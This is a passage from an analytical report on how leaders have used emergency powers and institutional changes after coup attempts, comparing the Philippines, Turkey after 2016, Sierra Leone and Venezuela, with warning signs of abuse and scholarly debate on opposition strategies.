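On 1 December 1989 part of the Philippine armed forces rebelled against President Corazon Aquino. She declared a national emergency on 6 December, but under the constitution she needed Congress to grant her temporary emergency powers. Congress passed *Republic Act No. 6826* (1989) on 19 December, and she signed it the next day. Open fighting had already stopped, but Congress justified the Act by the danger that remained: more than 2,000 participants were reportedly still at large, bombs were still going off in Manila, and some soldiers had waited to see who would win.

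Most of the powers the Act granted were economic. Aquino could fix maximum prices, seize hoarded food, ration fuel, push down interest rates, ease imports of buses and stagger working hours. She could temporarily take over a public utility or similar business, but only if it violated the policy declared in the Act, and she had to return it when she no longer needed it. Only two of the eleven powers dealt directly with the rebellion, letting her recover stray weapons and restrict military uniforms and equipment to authorised soldiers. The Act gave her no power to detain people without charge or to dismiss judges, and when she cut spending she had to respect civil servants' security of tenure.

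The Congress of the Philippines stated that nothing in the Act restricted the Bill of Rights. Aquino's rules had the force of law, but they took effect only two to five days after being published in two national newspapers. Congress also required her to report each measure within ten days, with her reasons, and to send a monthly account of everything she had done. The powers lapsed when Congress adjourned in June 1990, as the constitution requires, and the rules she had made under them lapsed too.

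The Act had weaknesses. The last power it granted was to take "such other measures as may be reasonable and necessary", limited only by the declared policy and the constitution. Anyone who broke one of the president's rules faced five to ten years in prison, a heavy fine or both. The power to stagger office hours is hard to connect to a mutiny, unless Congress was also trying to repair the economic damage. Still, the Act publicly named almost all of the powers, so critics could argue about each one.

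The Act became a precedent. In March 2020 the House of Representatives began debating emergency powers for President Rodrigo Duterte to fight Covid-19, and PNL Law's *Congressional Grant of Emergency Powers to the President* compared his request with Aquino's.

### The Philippines after an alleged plot in 2006

Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo issued Proclamation 1017 on 24 February 2006 without asking Congress for anything. Her government said it had foiled a plot by officers, communist rebels and opposition politicians. In January, four officers charged over an earlier mutiny had escaped from custody, and security forces had found a bomb at a military academy's reunion. A general and a colonel told the chief of staff, who took the general into custody, that soldiers would join protests against her. This was more than a rumour, but it was an alleged plot rather than a failed coup because no unit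 had openly tried to remove her.

The proclamation was aimed at more than the plotters. In the text, which the Supreme Court of the Philippines reproduced in its judgment in *David v. Arroyo*, Arroyo complained that parts of the national media had "recklessly magnified" the conspirators' claims and that the conspiracy was hurting the economy. She ordered the armed forces to enforce all laws and any decrees she might issue, in wording taken from Ferdinand Marcos's proclamation of martial law. Her chief of staff, Michael Defensor, announced that warrantless arrests and takeovers of media companies could begin. The police chief threatened to recommend a takeover of any outlet that contributed "to instability in the government". Police also arrested an opposition congressman, Crispin Beltran, on a 1985 warrant that his lawyer said a court had quashed long before.

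Some of the people who challenged the proclamation called it a way around the rules on martial law. Martial law lasts at most 60 days unless Congress extends it, Congress can revoke it, and the Supreme Court of the Philippines can review whether the facts justify it. Arroyo relied instead on her power to call out the armed forces against lawless violence, which had no such limits. The court accepted that she had used only this lesser power, but ruled that she could not "invoke a greater power" while acting under it, so the arrests, the newspaper raid and the threats to the media had no legal basis. The court also struck the words "acts of terrorism" from her order to the troops, because no Philippine law defined terrorism at the time and she alone would have decided what it meant.

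The court deferred to her far more on the facts. It asked whether she had acted arbitrarily rather than whether she was right, and it required the challengers to show that her decision was "totally bereft of factual basis". They offered nothing to refute the government's account, and few challengers could when the evidence is secret. The judges said that they could not investigate for themselves.

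Although Arroyo had lifted the emergency two months earlier, the judges ruled on 3 May because she might issue a similar proclamation. The vote was 11 to 3, according to Nordis Weekly's *SC upholds PP1017* (2006). The next day Defensor insisted, in Philstar's *Palace* (2006), that the president "was not deprived of any of her powers". He was right in that the court denied her only powers it said she had never had. The court punished none of the police officers, because nobody had identified them individually or given them a hearing. In June it rejected the government's appeal for reconsideration, and the Senate president, Franklin Drilon, urged the victims' lawyers to bring criminal charges, according to the Senate of the Philippines' *File charges against cops who committed illegal acts* (2006).

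### Speed or prior approval

A government under attack may have to act within hours. Members of parliament may be unable to reach the capital, some may belong to the conspiracy, and a public debate could reveal to the plotters what the government knows. If the law requires a vote before any troops move, a government that wants to survive will probably ignore the law.

The main argument for prior approval is Rossiter's rule that the people who will hold the power should not decide when it begins. In *David v. Arroyo* the Supreme Court of the Philippines quoted Frederick Watkins and Carl Friedrich, two other political scientists who agreed with him, before it let the president declare an emergency alone. Requiring approval also makes the government write down which powers it wants, so a court can later compare what officials did with what parliament allowed.

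Parliamentary approval can be a weak check when members are frightened or belong to the president's party. Turkey's parliament approved the emergency of July 2016 within a day. But a vote that quick also weakens the case for skipping parliamentary approval, because it shows that approval need not take long.

The events of 1989 suggest that the need for prior approval should depend on the type of power. The fighting was over before Congress lent Aquino any powers, so she evidently didn't need them to defeat the rebels. An executive can reasonably call out loyal troops and arrest people caught taking part in the attempt without waiting for approval. Powers to make rules, take over companies or restrict the press can usually wait a few days for a vote. If parliament can't meet, the executive can use these powers first, and they can lapse automatically unless parliament approves them soon afterwards.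 This arrangement would not stop a leader who controls parliament, but he at least couldn't claim that there was no time to ask. France's Article 16 goes much further, letting the president take exceptional powers after consultation alone.

### Warning signs

Some of these signs have innocent explanations, and a frightened government may show one or two of them. If several appear together, especially in the first days, there is good reason to suspect that the incumbent has aims beyond safety.

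- The government can't point to any open act against it, and all the evidence comes from its own security services.
- The stated grounds include criticism in the press, economic harm or ordinary opposition.
- The leader picks the legal form with the fewest checks, or issues decrees without declaring an emergency at all.
- Officials claim powers that the declaration doesn't contain, such as arrest without a warrant.
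- The orders rely on an offence that no law defines, so that the executive decides who has committed it.
- Police arrest members of parliament before it can vote on the emergency, or the leader dissolves it.
- The declaration has no end date, or its measures apply across the whole country when the attempt took place in one garrison.
- The state suspends treaty rights without giving notice, or gives a notice too vague for anyone to check whether each measure is necessary.

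## Ruling by decree and dismissing by list: Turkey after July 2016

Turkey's government followed the constitution when it declared a state of emergency in July 2016. A coup attempt had just failed, the cabinet put a time limit on the declaration, and parliament approved it the same day. Critics object mostly to the decrees that followed. Turkey is therefore a useful case for studying how much a government can do under a lawfully declared emergency.

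### Two years of emergency

On 15 July 2016 a group of army officers tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. They bombed parliament, blocked roads and bridges in major towns and seized a television station. Loyal troops and civilians resisted, and the attempt failed within hours, but the violence killed more than 200 people and injured thousands. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on Emergency Decree Laws Nos. 667-676* (2016) is the best independent account of the legal response in the first months. The commission is a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe. Six of its experts prepared the opinion, partly from interviews in Ankara.

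On 20 July the cabinet, chaired by Erdoğan, declared a 90-day state of emergency. Under the constitution it could then issue emergency decrees. It had to submit each decree to parliament on the day of publication, and parliament's rules gave members 30 days to vote on it. The first, Decree 667, took effect on 23 July.

Members of parliament had interrupted their summer recess to approve the emergency, but they didn't meet again until 1 October. The government argued that the 30 days began only when they returned. So Decree 667 had been in force for almost three months when parliament approved it on 18 October. The Venice Commission said the president or the speaker could have recalled members to vote on the decrees, and that it did not know why neither had. Even after the recess, parliament took more than 30 days to approve the next few decrees. When a committee reached Decree 697, the full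 house still hadn't approved 21 decrees, according to the committee's minutes in the records of parliament (TBMM).

The government issued 32 emergency decrees and extended the state of emergency seven times before it ended in July 2018, according to a briefing by the World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT).

### The threat as the government described it

The government blamed the coup attempt on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric living in the United States. His movement openly ran schools, charities and businesses. The government said the movement's members had also spent years secretly entering the army, police and courts. They allegedly rigged entrance exams for state institutions and fabricated evidence against their opponents, most notoriously in the Ergenekon and Balyoz trials, in which courts convicted many people.

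In December 2013 several members of the ruling party faced corruption accusations, which the government now regards as the Gülen movement's first coup attempt. It responded by closing some of the movement's main institutions and investigating or transferring officials it suspected. It said these steps achieved little because hidden members obstructed them. After the July 2016 coup attempt, some arrested plotters gave testimony that supported the government's account. Gülen, who died in 2024, denied any involvement.

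The Venice Commission left the dispute open. It noted that a very large part of Turkish society believed the government, and it accepted for its analysis that at least some of the plotters were Gülen's supporters.

If the government was even partly right about a secret network, its ordinary procedures were inadequate, because a disciplinary board can't investigate a network that some of its own members belong to. Without a membership list, investigators also have to rely on indirect evidence such as bank accounts and phone records. This evidence was hard to interpret because the movement also operated openly. State bodies had worked with its schools and foundations for years, and thousands of people had dealings with it for ordinary reasons. The commission thought the government went too far in presuming that all of them knew about a hidden purpose.

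It was also unclear when contact with the movement had become disloyal. The government pointed to December 2013, when Erdoğan, then prime minister, began to denounce it as criminal. The National Security Council described "parallel structures" as a threat in October 2014, without naming Gülen. As of December 2016 the government had been unable to cite a final court judgment that the movement was a terrorist organisation. A teacher who opened an account at the movement's bank in 2012 could hardly have known that it would later count against her. The Venice Commission asked the government to state the date by which it expected officials to have broken off contact.

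### How a dismissal worked

The decrees provided two ways to dismiss someone. Decree 667 required ministries and other public bodies to remove anyone they considered to have a "relation, connection or contact" with a terrorist organisation, or with any group the National Security Council regarded as a threat. Starting with Decree 668 of 25 July, the cabinet also dismissed people directly by listing their names in annexes to its decrees. Most of the more than 100,000 people who had lost their jobs by December 2016 were on these lists.

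The government never officially published its criteria for dismissal. It told the Venice Commission's experts that it combined several indications, including payments to the movement's bank, membership of a trade union linked to Gülen, and use of an encrypted messaging application called ByLock. A child's enrolment in one of the movement's schools, a newspaper subscription or information from a neighbour could also count. None of the decrees set a standard of proof. Officials did not see the evidence against them or get a chance to answer it before they were dismissed.

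Dismissed officials could never again work in the public sector or for a private security company. They lost their ranks and titles, and those in staff housing had fifteen days to leave. The state cancelled their passports and could also cancel those of their husbands or wives. Because the names were public, private employers were reluctant to hire dismissed officials. The authorities also revoked the teaching licences of 22,474 people, which shut them out of private schools too. A dismissed teacher interviewed for Amnesty International's *Dönüşü Olmayan İhraçlar* (roughly, "dismissals with no way back") described a couple who both lost their jobs overnight and could do no other work.

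The government insisted that it had assessed every official separately. The Venice Commission replied that nobody could check this without individual decisions, and the two decisions it examined gave little sign of individual assessment. On 4 August the Constitutional Court used Decree 667 to remove two of its own members. It held that no particular kind of evidence was necessary, and that it was enough for an absolute majority of the judges to have formed a "conviction" that a link existed. It cited no evidence against either member. On 31 August the High Council of Judges and Prosecutors, which supervises the judiciary, dismissed several thousand judges and prosecutors in a single decision. The decision spent 60 pages on the history and methods of Gülen's movement, but contained no specific evidence against the people on the attached list.

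A history lecturer in Ankara, whom the European Court of Human Rights calls İ.Ç., lost his post in August 2016. His university told him only that it had ended his contract under an emergency decree. When he sued, the university said that the Council of Higher Education had written to say he was on a list of ByLock users. In March 2017 he asked the judges to order the authorities to produce the information behind this claim. The judges refused without giving a reason and upheld the dismissal.

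İ.Ç. won his case in Strasbourg in January 2026, more than nine years after losing his job, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *European rights court rules Turkey violated lecturer’s fair trial rights*. The center is an advocacy group that is highly critical of Erdoğan's government. The European Court held that even during an emergency, judges must provide enough oversight to prevent arbitrary decisions. İ.Ç. was relatively fortunate to get a hearing in a Turkish court at all.

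### Why no court stopped it

The government maintained that the lists of names annexed to its decrees were part of the decrees and had the force of law, so a dismissal by list was legislation. Administrative courts can annul a ministry's decisions but not a law, and individuals cannot petition the Constitutional Court directly against legislation. People whom the cabinet dismissed by list therefore apparently could not go to court, unlike colleagues whom a ministry had dismissed. The Venice Commission found no reason why some people were on the lists and others were not, and concluded that the government had unfettered power to decide who had access to justice.

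The remaining possibility was that the Constitutional Court would review the decrees themselves. Article 148 of the constitution forbids challenges to the form or substance of emergency decrees, but in 1991 the court had held that it could still check whether a decree went beyond the period or region of the emergency. Under that ruling, the court could review a rule meant to outlast the emergency, even if the government called it an emergency decree.

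The main opposition party, the CHP, relied on this when it challenged Decree 667 in September 2016, arguing that some of the measures were permanent. On 13 October the court rejected the case. It abandoned its earlier approach and read Article 148 literally, as a complete ban on review.

The literal reading left the cabinet to decide for itself what counted as an emergency measure. It has some basis, since the text is quite clear and the judges of 1991 had arguably stretched its meaning. But the judges of 2016 had used Decree 667 to dismiss two colleagues ten weeks before they ruled, so a ruling against the decree would have undermined their own decision. They may also have feared for their posts. The Venice Commission warned that mass dismissals could make judges reluctant to overturn emergency measures, though nobody has shown that fear decided this case.

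Parliament's delays in approving decrees also delayed judicial review, because the Constitutional Court could in principle review a decree only once parliament had approved it and it had become an ordinary law. By early November 2016 the court had received more than 45,000 individual complaints about the emergency measures, most of them about dismissals. The European Court offered no quick alternative, because it expected applicants to try the Turkish courts first.

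### What would have been enough

The Venice Commission accepted "without any reservation" that the coup attempt was an emergency threatening the life of the nation, and that the state needed to remove people who were clearly implicated. But it objected to the measures Turkey took, and for most of them it described a milder alternative that would have dealt with the same danger.

| What the government did | What the Venice Commission thought sufficient |
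|---|---|
| Dismissed suspected officials for life | Suspend them until someone had examined their cases individually |
| Dissolved organisations and confiscated their property | Freeze large sums and appoint temporary administrators until a court ruled |
| Named people and organisations in decrees | Issue general rules, and let the competent bodies give reasoned decisions in each case |
| Changed permanent laws by decree | Pass ordinary legislation after the emergency |

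Suspending officers would have protected the government almost as well as dismissing them, because a suspended officer can't command a tank either. Suspension would also have been much easier to reverse after a mistake. The state would have had to keep tens of thousands of cases open and perhaps pay people it distrusted, but that administrative burden doesn't explain the lifetime ban or the evictions. The commission could not see how evicting an official's family would help prevent another coup.

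Turkey's own emergency law supported the milder approach. The constitution requires a statute to define in advance what the government may do in an emergency. The 1983 statute then in force did not list dismissing public servants among the permitted measures, and it allowed the government to suspend an association for at most three months, after considering the individual case. In Decree 667 alone, the government permanently closed more than 2,000 private institutions, including 934 schools and 1,125 associations. It argued that its decrees ranked equally with the 1983 law and could therefore depart from it. The commission pointed out that, if this were right, the advance limits would have no purpose.

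The government also let the police hold suspects for up to 30 days before a judge saw them. The European Court had earlier accepted seven days for terrorism suspects in the United Kingdom and rejected fourteen in a Turkish case, both during declared emergencies. By the government's figures, the police had arrested 45,225 people in the Gülen investigations by late October 2016. Most saw a judge within five days, but about 2,500 waited more than fifteen. Officials who carried out the decrees received immunity from legal liability, including criminal liability. The government said this was only meant to reassure officials who had to depart from ordinary rules, and that it did not cover personal crimes. The commission considered the immunity a dangerous message to send to people guarding detainees and urged the government to repeal it.

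The commission was more cautious about whether the emergency should have continued. In October 2016 the government justified the first extension by arguing that there was a risk of a second coup because many of Gülen's supporters were still in office. The commission called this "highly speculative" after so many dismissals and arrests, but left it to the courts to decide whether the extension was justified. The government's claim was difficult to disprove because officials could cite each new dismissal as evidence of how far the network had spread.

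### The Inquiry Commission

The Venice Commission and the Council of Europe's secretary general proposed a special body to review the dismissals one by one, whose decisions the courts could check. In January 2017 the government created an Inquiry Commission by another decree. It started work about six months later and issued its first decisions in January 2018. In 2017 the European Court ruled that applicants had to go through the Inquiry Commission before coming to Strasbourg, which kept many cases out of that court for years.

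Over the whole emergency, the government used decrees to dismiss 125,678 people from public service, strip 3,213 people of their ranks, cut off 270 students abroad and close 2,761 institutions. These measures total 131,922, according to official figures in a question in the records of the Turkish parliament (TBMM).

According to the OMCT, the Inquiry Commission's report for 2021 counted 126,783 applications. The commission had decided 120,703 of them, accepting 16,060 (13.3 per cent) and rejecting 104,643. Even if it had accepted all of the roughly 6,000 still open, the rate would have reached only 17.5 per cent of all applications. Hürriyet Daily News' *Some 95 percent of OHAL applications concluded* (OHAL is the Turkish abbreviation for the state of emergency) reported that only 61 of the acceptances concerned closed institutions such as associations, dormitories and newspapers. The rest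 concerned almost 16,000 individuals, or about 13 per cent of the number dismissed. This count does not include everyone who got a job back, because the government had already restored thousands of officials in later decrees.

The acceptance rate also rose over time. According to another question in the records of the TBMM, the commission had accepted 5,250 of 70,406 applications, or 7.5 per cent, by May 2019. Of the roughly 50,000 it decided between then and the 2021 report, it accepted more than 21 per cent. The commission may have become more lenient, or it may have dealt with different kinds of cases first.

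The commission rejected almost seven in eight complaints, but that does not by itself vindicate the lists. Its founding law, as quoted by the Constitutional Court of Turkey, required it to decide on the file alone, so applicants could not question witnesses. According to the OMCT, many rejections relied on secret witness statements and intelligence information. The commission said, as Hürriyet reported, that it gave reasons in every case and never rejected anyone solely for a newspaper subscription, an association membership or a child's school. That is stricter than the test in the decrees, where any "contact" was enough. Still, a body that consults the same intelligence files as the government will tend to agree with it and repeat some of its mistakes. The 13 per cent is better read as a minimum for the share of dismissals that were unjustified, since the government created the body that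 reviewed them.

### What outlasted the emergency

On 16 April 2017, with the emergency still in force, Turkey held a referendum on replacing its parliamentary system with an executive presidency. Voters narrowly approved the change. The OMCT argues that the emergency prevented a democratic debate, and the government had certainly used its decrees to close media outlets (166 by the OMCT's count). On polling day the electoral council decided to count 1.5 million ballots that lacked an official stamp. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly criticised this decision and the unfairness of the campaign. The result may have reflected what most voters wanted, but a government that can close newspapers by decree should not hold a vote on its own powers. Turkey's government would have lost little by waiting until the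 emergency ended.

A week after the emergency ended in July 2018, parliament passed Law 7145, which kept several of the emergency powers for an initial three years. Judges could extend police custody to a maximum of twelve days, and provincial governors could restrict or ban meetings. A future government would need to declare a new emergency to issue emergency decrees, but the police and the governors kept most of their powers.

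The government made other changes by amending permanent laws, so they needed no renewal. It ended the election of university rectors this way. In Decree 674 of September 2016, it amended the law on municipalities to let it replace mayors suspended for supporting terrorism, and it began to install trustees in place of elected local leaders. The OMCT says the government still uses this power extensively against towns run by opposition parties. Mayors had no evident connection with the army mutiny, and the commission thought such changes belonged in an ordinary bill.

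The criminal cases have lasted longest. More than 127,000 people have been convicted of links to Gülen's movement since 2016, and 10,485 are still in prison, according to justice ministry figures in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *European rights court faults Turkey for unfair trials of 591 people*. The courts convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a former teacher, of such links, relying decisively on his alleged use of ByLock and citing his membership of a trade union and an association as supporting evidence.

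In September 2023 the European Court's Grand Chamber found that Turkey had violated Yalçınkaya's right to a fair trial, his freedom of association and the ban on punishment without law. Membership of a terrorist organisation requires intent, but the Turkish courts had treated using an app as proof of it. That created an almost automatic presumption of guilt, and Yalçınkaya had no adequate means of challenging the data. The Court called the problem systemic, and about 8,500 similar applications were pending when it ruled.

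Turkey has changed its practice only in part. In the Council of Europe's *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2025), the committee that supervises judgments welcomed examples of Turkey's highest criminal court properly examining intent. It asked for evidence by the end of June 2026 that the lower courts were doing the same, and for measures to deal with the many repeated cases. Meanwhile the European Court kept finding violations for large groups of applicants, 239 in July 2025 and 2,420 in December. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR found rights violations affecting over 8,000 people in Turkey’s post-coup crackdown* reports that by July 2026 the court had issued 114 judgments on the crackdown as a whole, affecting 8,056 people. In autumn 2026 the court found violations for the 591 applicants as well. It awarded them no compensation and said that the best remedy would in principle be to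 reopen their trials, which each applicant now has to request from the court system that convicted them.

The prosecutions extended beyond Gülen's movement. Osman Kavala, a businessman and human-rights defender, has been in custody since October 2017. Prosecutors suspected him of trying to overthrow the government during the Gezi Park protests of 2013 and of a role in the 2016 coup attempt. In August 2026 the European Court of Human Rights (2026) held by 15 votes to 2 that Turkey had prosecuted him to silence him and must release him. The court linked the case to structural weaknesses in the independence of Turkey's judges, which make it easier for the executive to influence politically sensitive decisions.

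### How much had begun before 2016

The government's conflict with Gülen's movement predated the coup attempt. The government had spent more than two years closing the movement's institutions and moving its suspected members out of sensitive posts, and prosecutors had indicted hundreds of people. Erdoğan also had a personal reason to want the movement gone, because the investigations of December 2013 had implicated members of his family and inner circle. The speed of the purge suggests earlier preparation too. The cabinet published tens of thousands of names within weeks, so officials already had files on these people, or nobody examined them properly, or both.

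Other targets had also angered the government before July. In January 2016 the group Academics for Peace signed a petition against curfews and rights violations in the largely Kurdish south-east. About 400 signatories later lost their jobs, by the OMCT's count. The petition had nothing to do with the coup attempt, but the decrees covered any group the government considered terrorist. In 2019 the Constitutional Court found that convicting ten signatories had violated their freedom of expression, but the Inquiry Commission and some lower courts ignored the ruling.

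All this fits Powell and colleagues' argument that a failed coup reinforces what the leader was already doing. But besides speeding this up, the attempt gave the government new powers. The government had been transferring and disciplining officials one at a time, which by its own account was not working. After the attempt, it could remove a hundred thousand people in five months, with no hearings and little risk of losing in court. It is hard to see how it could have obtained those powers otherwise. Whether Erdoğan would have won an executive presidency anyway is much less certain. Voters approved it only narrowly, so a fairer campaign, or one without a recent coup attempt to point to, could have produced a different result.

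### Warning signs

Seven of the ten warning signs below had appeared by the end of August 2016, within seven weeks of the coup attempt and before the referendum. All ten come from a single case, chosen because it went badly, so they can't show how often emergency measures like these lead to a lasting concentration of power.

| Sign | When it appeared in Turkey |
|---|---|
| Penalties that outlast the emergency, such as lifetime bans and confiscation | 22 July 2016 |
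| "Contact" with a group as grounds for dismissal, with no date from which it counts | 22 July |
| Immunity for the officials who carry out the decrees | 22 July |
| Decrees that contain the names of people | 25 July |
| Emergency decrees that amend permanent laws | By 31 July |
| Judges removed under a decree that their court may later have to review | 4 August |
| Parliament in recess while its deadline for voting on a decree passes | Late August |
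| An extension justified by enemies who supposedly remain after a mass purge | October |
| A court that gives up a power of review it used to claim | 13 October |
| A vote on the leader's own powers during the emergency | April 2017 |

A late vote or a dismissal list doesn't prove bad faith, since parliament may be disorganised and the cabinet may use lists because they are quick. One way to test a government's good faith is to ask for the written decisions in a few cases chosen at random. If officials examined a person's conduct, they can produce a page of reasons, even if they must withhold an informant's name. In December 2016, when Turkey's government had already dismissed more than 100,000 people, the Venice Commission was still asking for such decisions.

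## Weakening courts, parliaments and army command

Turkey's parliament and Constitutional Court stayed in place after July 2016 but deferred to the government on most important matters. Other leaders who survived a coup changed the institutions themselves, by replacing army commanders, adding judges to the highest court or rewriting the president's powers. Such changes can do more lasting damage than a state of emergency because they don't expire. Power can also shift from the incumbent to the general who defeated the plotters or the judges who try them.

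### Sierra Leone: a rival army and a new constitution

Siaka Stevens won Sierra Leone's election in March 1967, but the army commander stopped him from taking office. He became prime minister only in April 1968, after other soldiers overthrew the military government. He therefore had good reason to worry about the army long before it attacked him. In 1969 he pensioned off officers from the Mende ethnic group. In September 1970 several ministers from another group, the Temne, left his cabinet and founded an opposition party. The party's leader was close to the head of the army, Brigadier John Bangura, who was also Temne. Stevens banned the party the next month, began to purge Temne officers and hired bodyguards from neighbouring Guinea.

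On 23 March 1971 Major Falawa Jawara led an attack on Stevens's residence. When it failed, Bangura took over the coup and announced it on the radio. Stevens went into hiding and the army split. The coup nearly succeeded, but the army's third-in-command denounced it in a broadcast, and other senior officers then arrested Bangura.

Three days after the attack, Stevens signed a defence pact with Guinea's president, Sékou Touré. The first of 200 to 300 Guinean soldiers arrived on 28 March. Stevens paid soldiers loyal to him about 40,000 leones to accept the foreign troops and give up their weapons. On 4 April he proposed a new paramilitary force, the Internal Security Unit, arguing that the country could not afford a large army. He also gave command of the army to Joseph Momoh, a 34-year-old colonel from his ethnic group, the Limba, who had passed him intelligence during the coup attempt. Momoh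 did not object to the rival force.

In mid-April parliament approved a republican constitution and promptly amended it to make Stevens an executive president, with more power over political and military appointments. An earlier prime minister, Albert Margai, had introduced a draft of this constitution between 1964 and 1967, but it had stalled. Stevens used the weeks after the coup attempt to pass it and to add an executive presidency for himself.

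Stevens's personalism score rose from 0.251 before the attempt to 0.585 after it, on a scale from 0 to 1. This increase of 0.334 is more than five times the 0.06 that a failed coup typically adds in the first year, so Sierra Leone is a poor guide to what usually happens. The yearly scores can't show how much of the increase came in the first month, and some of it may reflect the purge of Temne officers that was already under way.

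Stevens had a real security problem, and the Guinean troops were a direct response to it. His measures ended a run of coups that had begun in 1967. But the Internal Security Unit went on to gather information on opponents and repress them, and it helped his party win 84 of 85 contested seats in the 1973 election. He stayed in power until 1985, when he handed over to Momoh.

### Venezuela: twelve more judges

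Hugo Chávez lost Venezuela's presidency for about two days in April 2002. Business and union leaders and private media had called for his removal, and on 11 April the organisers of a huge opposition march diverted it to the presidential palace, where his supporters had gathered. Nineteen people died in the violence that followed, and the military took Chávez into custody. Pedro Carmona, the head of the main business association, declared himself president, closed the National Assembly and annulled the constitution. Chávez's supporters rallied, and the military returned him to office.

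The government began with the army. Gamboa (2017), in *Opposition at the Margins*, reports that the government charged two generals and two admirals with rebellion, and that by September 2002 it had demoted, dismissed or forced into retirement about 200 officers. Eugenio Martínez, a journalist whom Gamboa interviewed, thought the coup gave Chávez "the legitimacy, the reasons, and the information" to do this. Political scientists give a similar explanation for purges in dictatorships, although Chávez was an elected president.

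The Supreme Tribunal, Venezuela's highest court, was harder to control. Lawyers generally believed its twenty judges were evenly divided between Chávez's allies and his opponents. In August 2002 a slim majority held that there was not enough evidence to open a criminal investigation of four generals accused of taking part in the coup. Human Rights Watch's *The Courts* reports that the judges ruled this way after replacing two of Chávez's allies on the panel with substitutes. According to Gamboa, they argued that the officers had merely filled a "power vacuum". The government had reason to be angry, since soldiers had held the president in custody while Carmona closed the legislature.

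The next day Chávez's supporters in the National Assembly set up a commission to investigate the judges. In December the assembly voted to annul the appointment of Franklin Arrieche, who had written the ruling, on the unrelated ground that he had given false information about his qualifications. The government did not have the two-thirds majority that the constitution required to remove a judge. Arrieche appealed to his own court, which blocked his removal for almost two years.

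In May 2004 the governing coalition used its narrow majority to pass a law that got around this obstacle. The law enlarged the court from 20 to 32 judges, adding two to each of its six chambers. A candidate who failed to win two thirds of the assembly in three votes needed only a simple majority in the fourth. The assembly could also "nullify" a judge's appointment by simple majority, for example if the judge's public attitude undermined the court's prestige. Some supporters of the law said that the judges had too much work, but four serving judges and a former one told Human Rights Watch that only two of the six chambers had trouble keeping up.

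The assembly removed Arrieche in June. Two other judges retired in July to avoid indefinite suspension, and a few months later the court revoked its ruling on the generals. In December the coalition filled the twelve new seats and five vacancies in one day, choosing 17 of the 32 judges. Pedro Carreño, a pro-government congressman, said beforehand that the list of candidates contained "no one who will act against us". Human Rights Watch's *Venezuela Chavez Allies Pack Supreme Court* (2004) called the appointments a severe blow to judicial independence.

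The effects reached well beyond the cases about the coup. The Supreme Tribunal appoints and removes Venezuela's other judges, and a commission led by one of its new members, Luis Velázquez Alvaray, removed about 400 of them. Velázquez had been one of the main sponsors of the 2004 law in the assembly. When lawyers challenged that law, the court refused to exclude him and two other new judges from the case, although their seats depended on the result. After three years it dismissed the challenges because the challengers had supposedly lost interest.

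It is less clear how much of this the coup caused. The two judges who retired had angered the government in March 2004 by ruling in favour of a referendum on removing Chávez from office, after the electoral council rejected 876,017 of the 2,708,510 signatures supporting it. The government enlarged the court two months after that ruling and more than two years after the coup, so the referendum better explains the timing. But the coup gave the law's supporters a way to defend it. Iris Varela, a leading member of the coalition, said the law would remove ten "coup-backing justices".

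### Whether the opposition brought this on itself

Gamboa argues that opponents of an elected leader who is weakening democracy can make it easier for him to do so. She classifies their strategies by method and goal. Institutional methods include lawsuits, votes in parliament and election campaigns, while extra-institutional ones include strikes, boycotts and coups. Moderate goals are limited to stopping particular measures, while radical goals include removing the leader before his term ends. She sees the danger in combining extra-institutional methods with radical goals, which reduces support for the opposition at home and abroad and gives the leader an excuse to remove its members from positions they still hold.

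When Chávez took office, his opponents had support in the army, the state oil company, the private media, the courts and the legislature. Gamboa traces how they lost several of these positions:

| What the opposition did | What it lost, according to Gamboa |
|---|---|
| Coup, April 2002 | Its influence in the armed forces |
| Strike to force Chávez out, December 2002 to early 2003 | The state oil company, where the government dismissed about 18,000 employees |
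| Boycott of the legislative election, 2005 | Every seat in the National Assembly, although polls suggested it could have won about 30 per cent |

The coup also helped Chávez with the public. His approval rose from 35 per cent in February 2002 to 45 per cent in June. After the boycott, the average time the assembly took to pass a government bill fell from 217 days to 37.

Gamboa compares Venezuela with Colombia, where President Álvaro Uribe also tried to weaken the courts and extend his time in office. One of Uribe's bills would have let security forces search homes and detain terrorism suspects without a court order. His opponents held only about a quarter of the seats in congress, but during a chaotic vote on the bill they made sure that the official record noted a breach of procedure. The Constitutional Court later struck the bill down because of that breach. The court also eventually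 stopped Uribe from seeking a third term.

Gamboa's argument explains the loss of the army well, but the loss of the Supreme Tribunal less well. The opposition still had half the court after both the coup and the strike, and its members in the assembly delayed the 2004 law for more than a year. By then the opposition was mainly using the methods Gamboa recommends, including a petition for a referendum that the constitution allowed, but the government took over the court anyway. The coup may have contributed indirectly by discrediting the opposition, but the opposition's radical methods did not lead directly to the loss of the court, as they did to the loss of the army.

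In *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, Cleary and Öztürk extend Gamboa's argument to five countries. They use a simpler distinction, calling any attempt to remove the leader other than by election radical, even through the courts. For example, a Turkish prosecutor tried to have the ruling party banned in 2008. The attempt narrowly failed, and two years later it helped the party win a referendum that gave it more influence over the judiciary. Thailand's opposition boycotted an election and welcomed the coup that removed Thaksin Shinawatra in 2006, but his allies won the next election and the conflict continued until the army took power again in 2014.

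In Ecuador, by contrast, the opponents of President Rafael Correa mostly kept to elections, lawsuits and protests against particular policies. When a crowd chanted for Correa to go, Jaime Nebot, a protest leader, answered that they would have to remove him at the ballot box. Correa did not run in 2017, and his successor restored presidential term limits. The fifth country, Bolivia, was harder to judge. Protests and pressure from the army forced President Evo Morales to resign in 2019, and Cleary and Öztürk, writing afterward, thought democracy was unlikely to recover quickly. But Morales's party won the October 2020 election and took office.

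Five cases are too few to separate the effect of the opposition's choices from the effect of the leader's strength. Cleary and Öztürk found that opponents tend to become radical after losing a second major election, when the leader is already strong and elections look hopeless. Such a leader might have broken democracy whatever the opposition did. Cleary and Öztürk concede in their online appendix that nobody can be certain a more moderate opposition would have saved democracy in Venezuela. Ecuador's opposition also benefited from an economic downturn that reduced support for Correa.

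Nord and Lindberg (2025) also say that irregular attempts to remove a leader who is weakening democracy will most likely end in democratic breakdown. But they cite Cleary and Öztürk for this, so their statement isn't independent confirmation. They report that democracy broke down in 40 of the 49 episodes of decline since 1994 whose outcome is known, or almost 82 per cent. When breakdown is that common, researchers would have to compare irregular attempts with moderate resistance to show that the attempts made it more likely.

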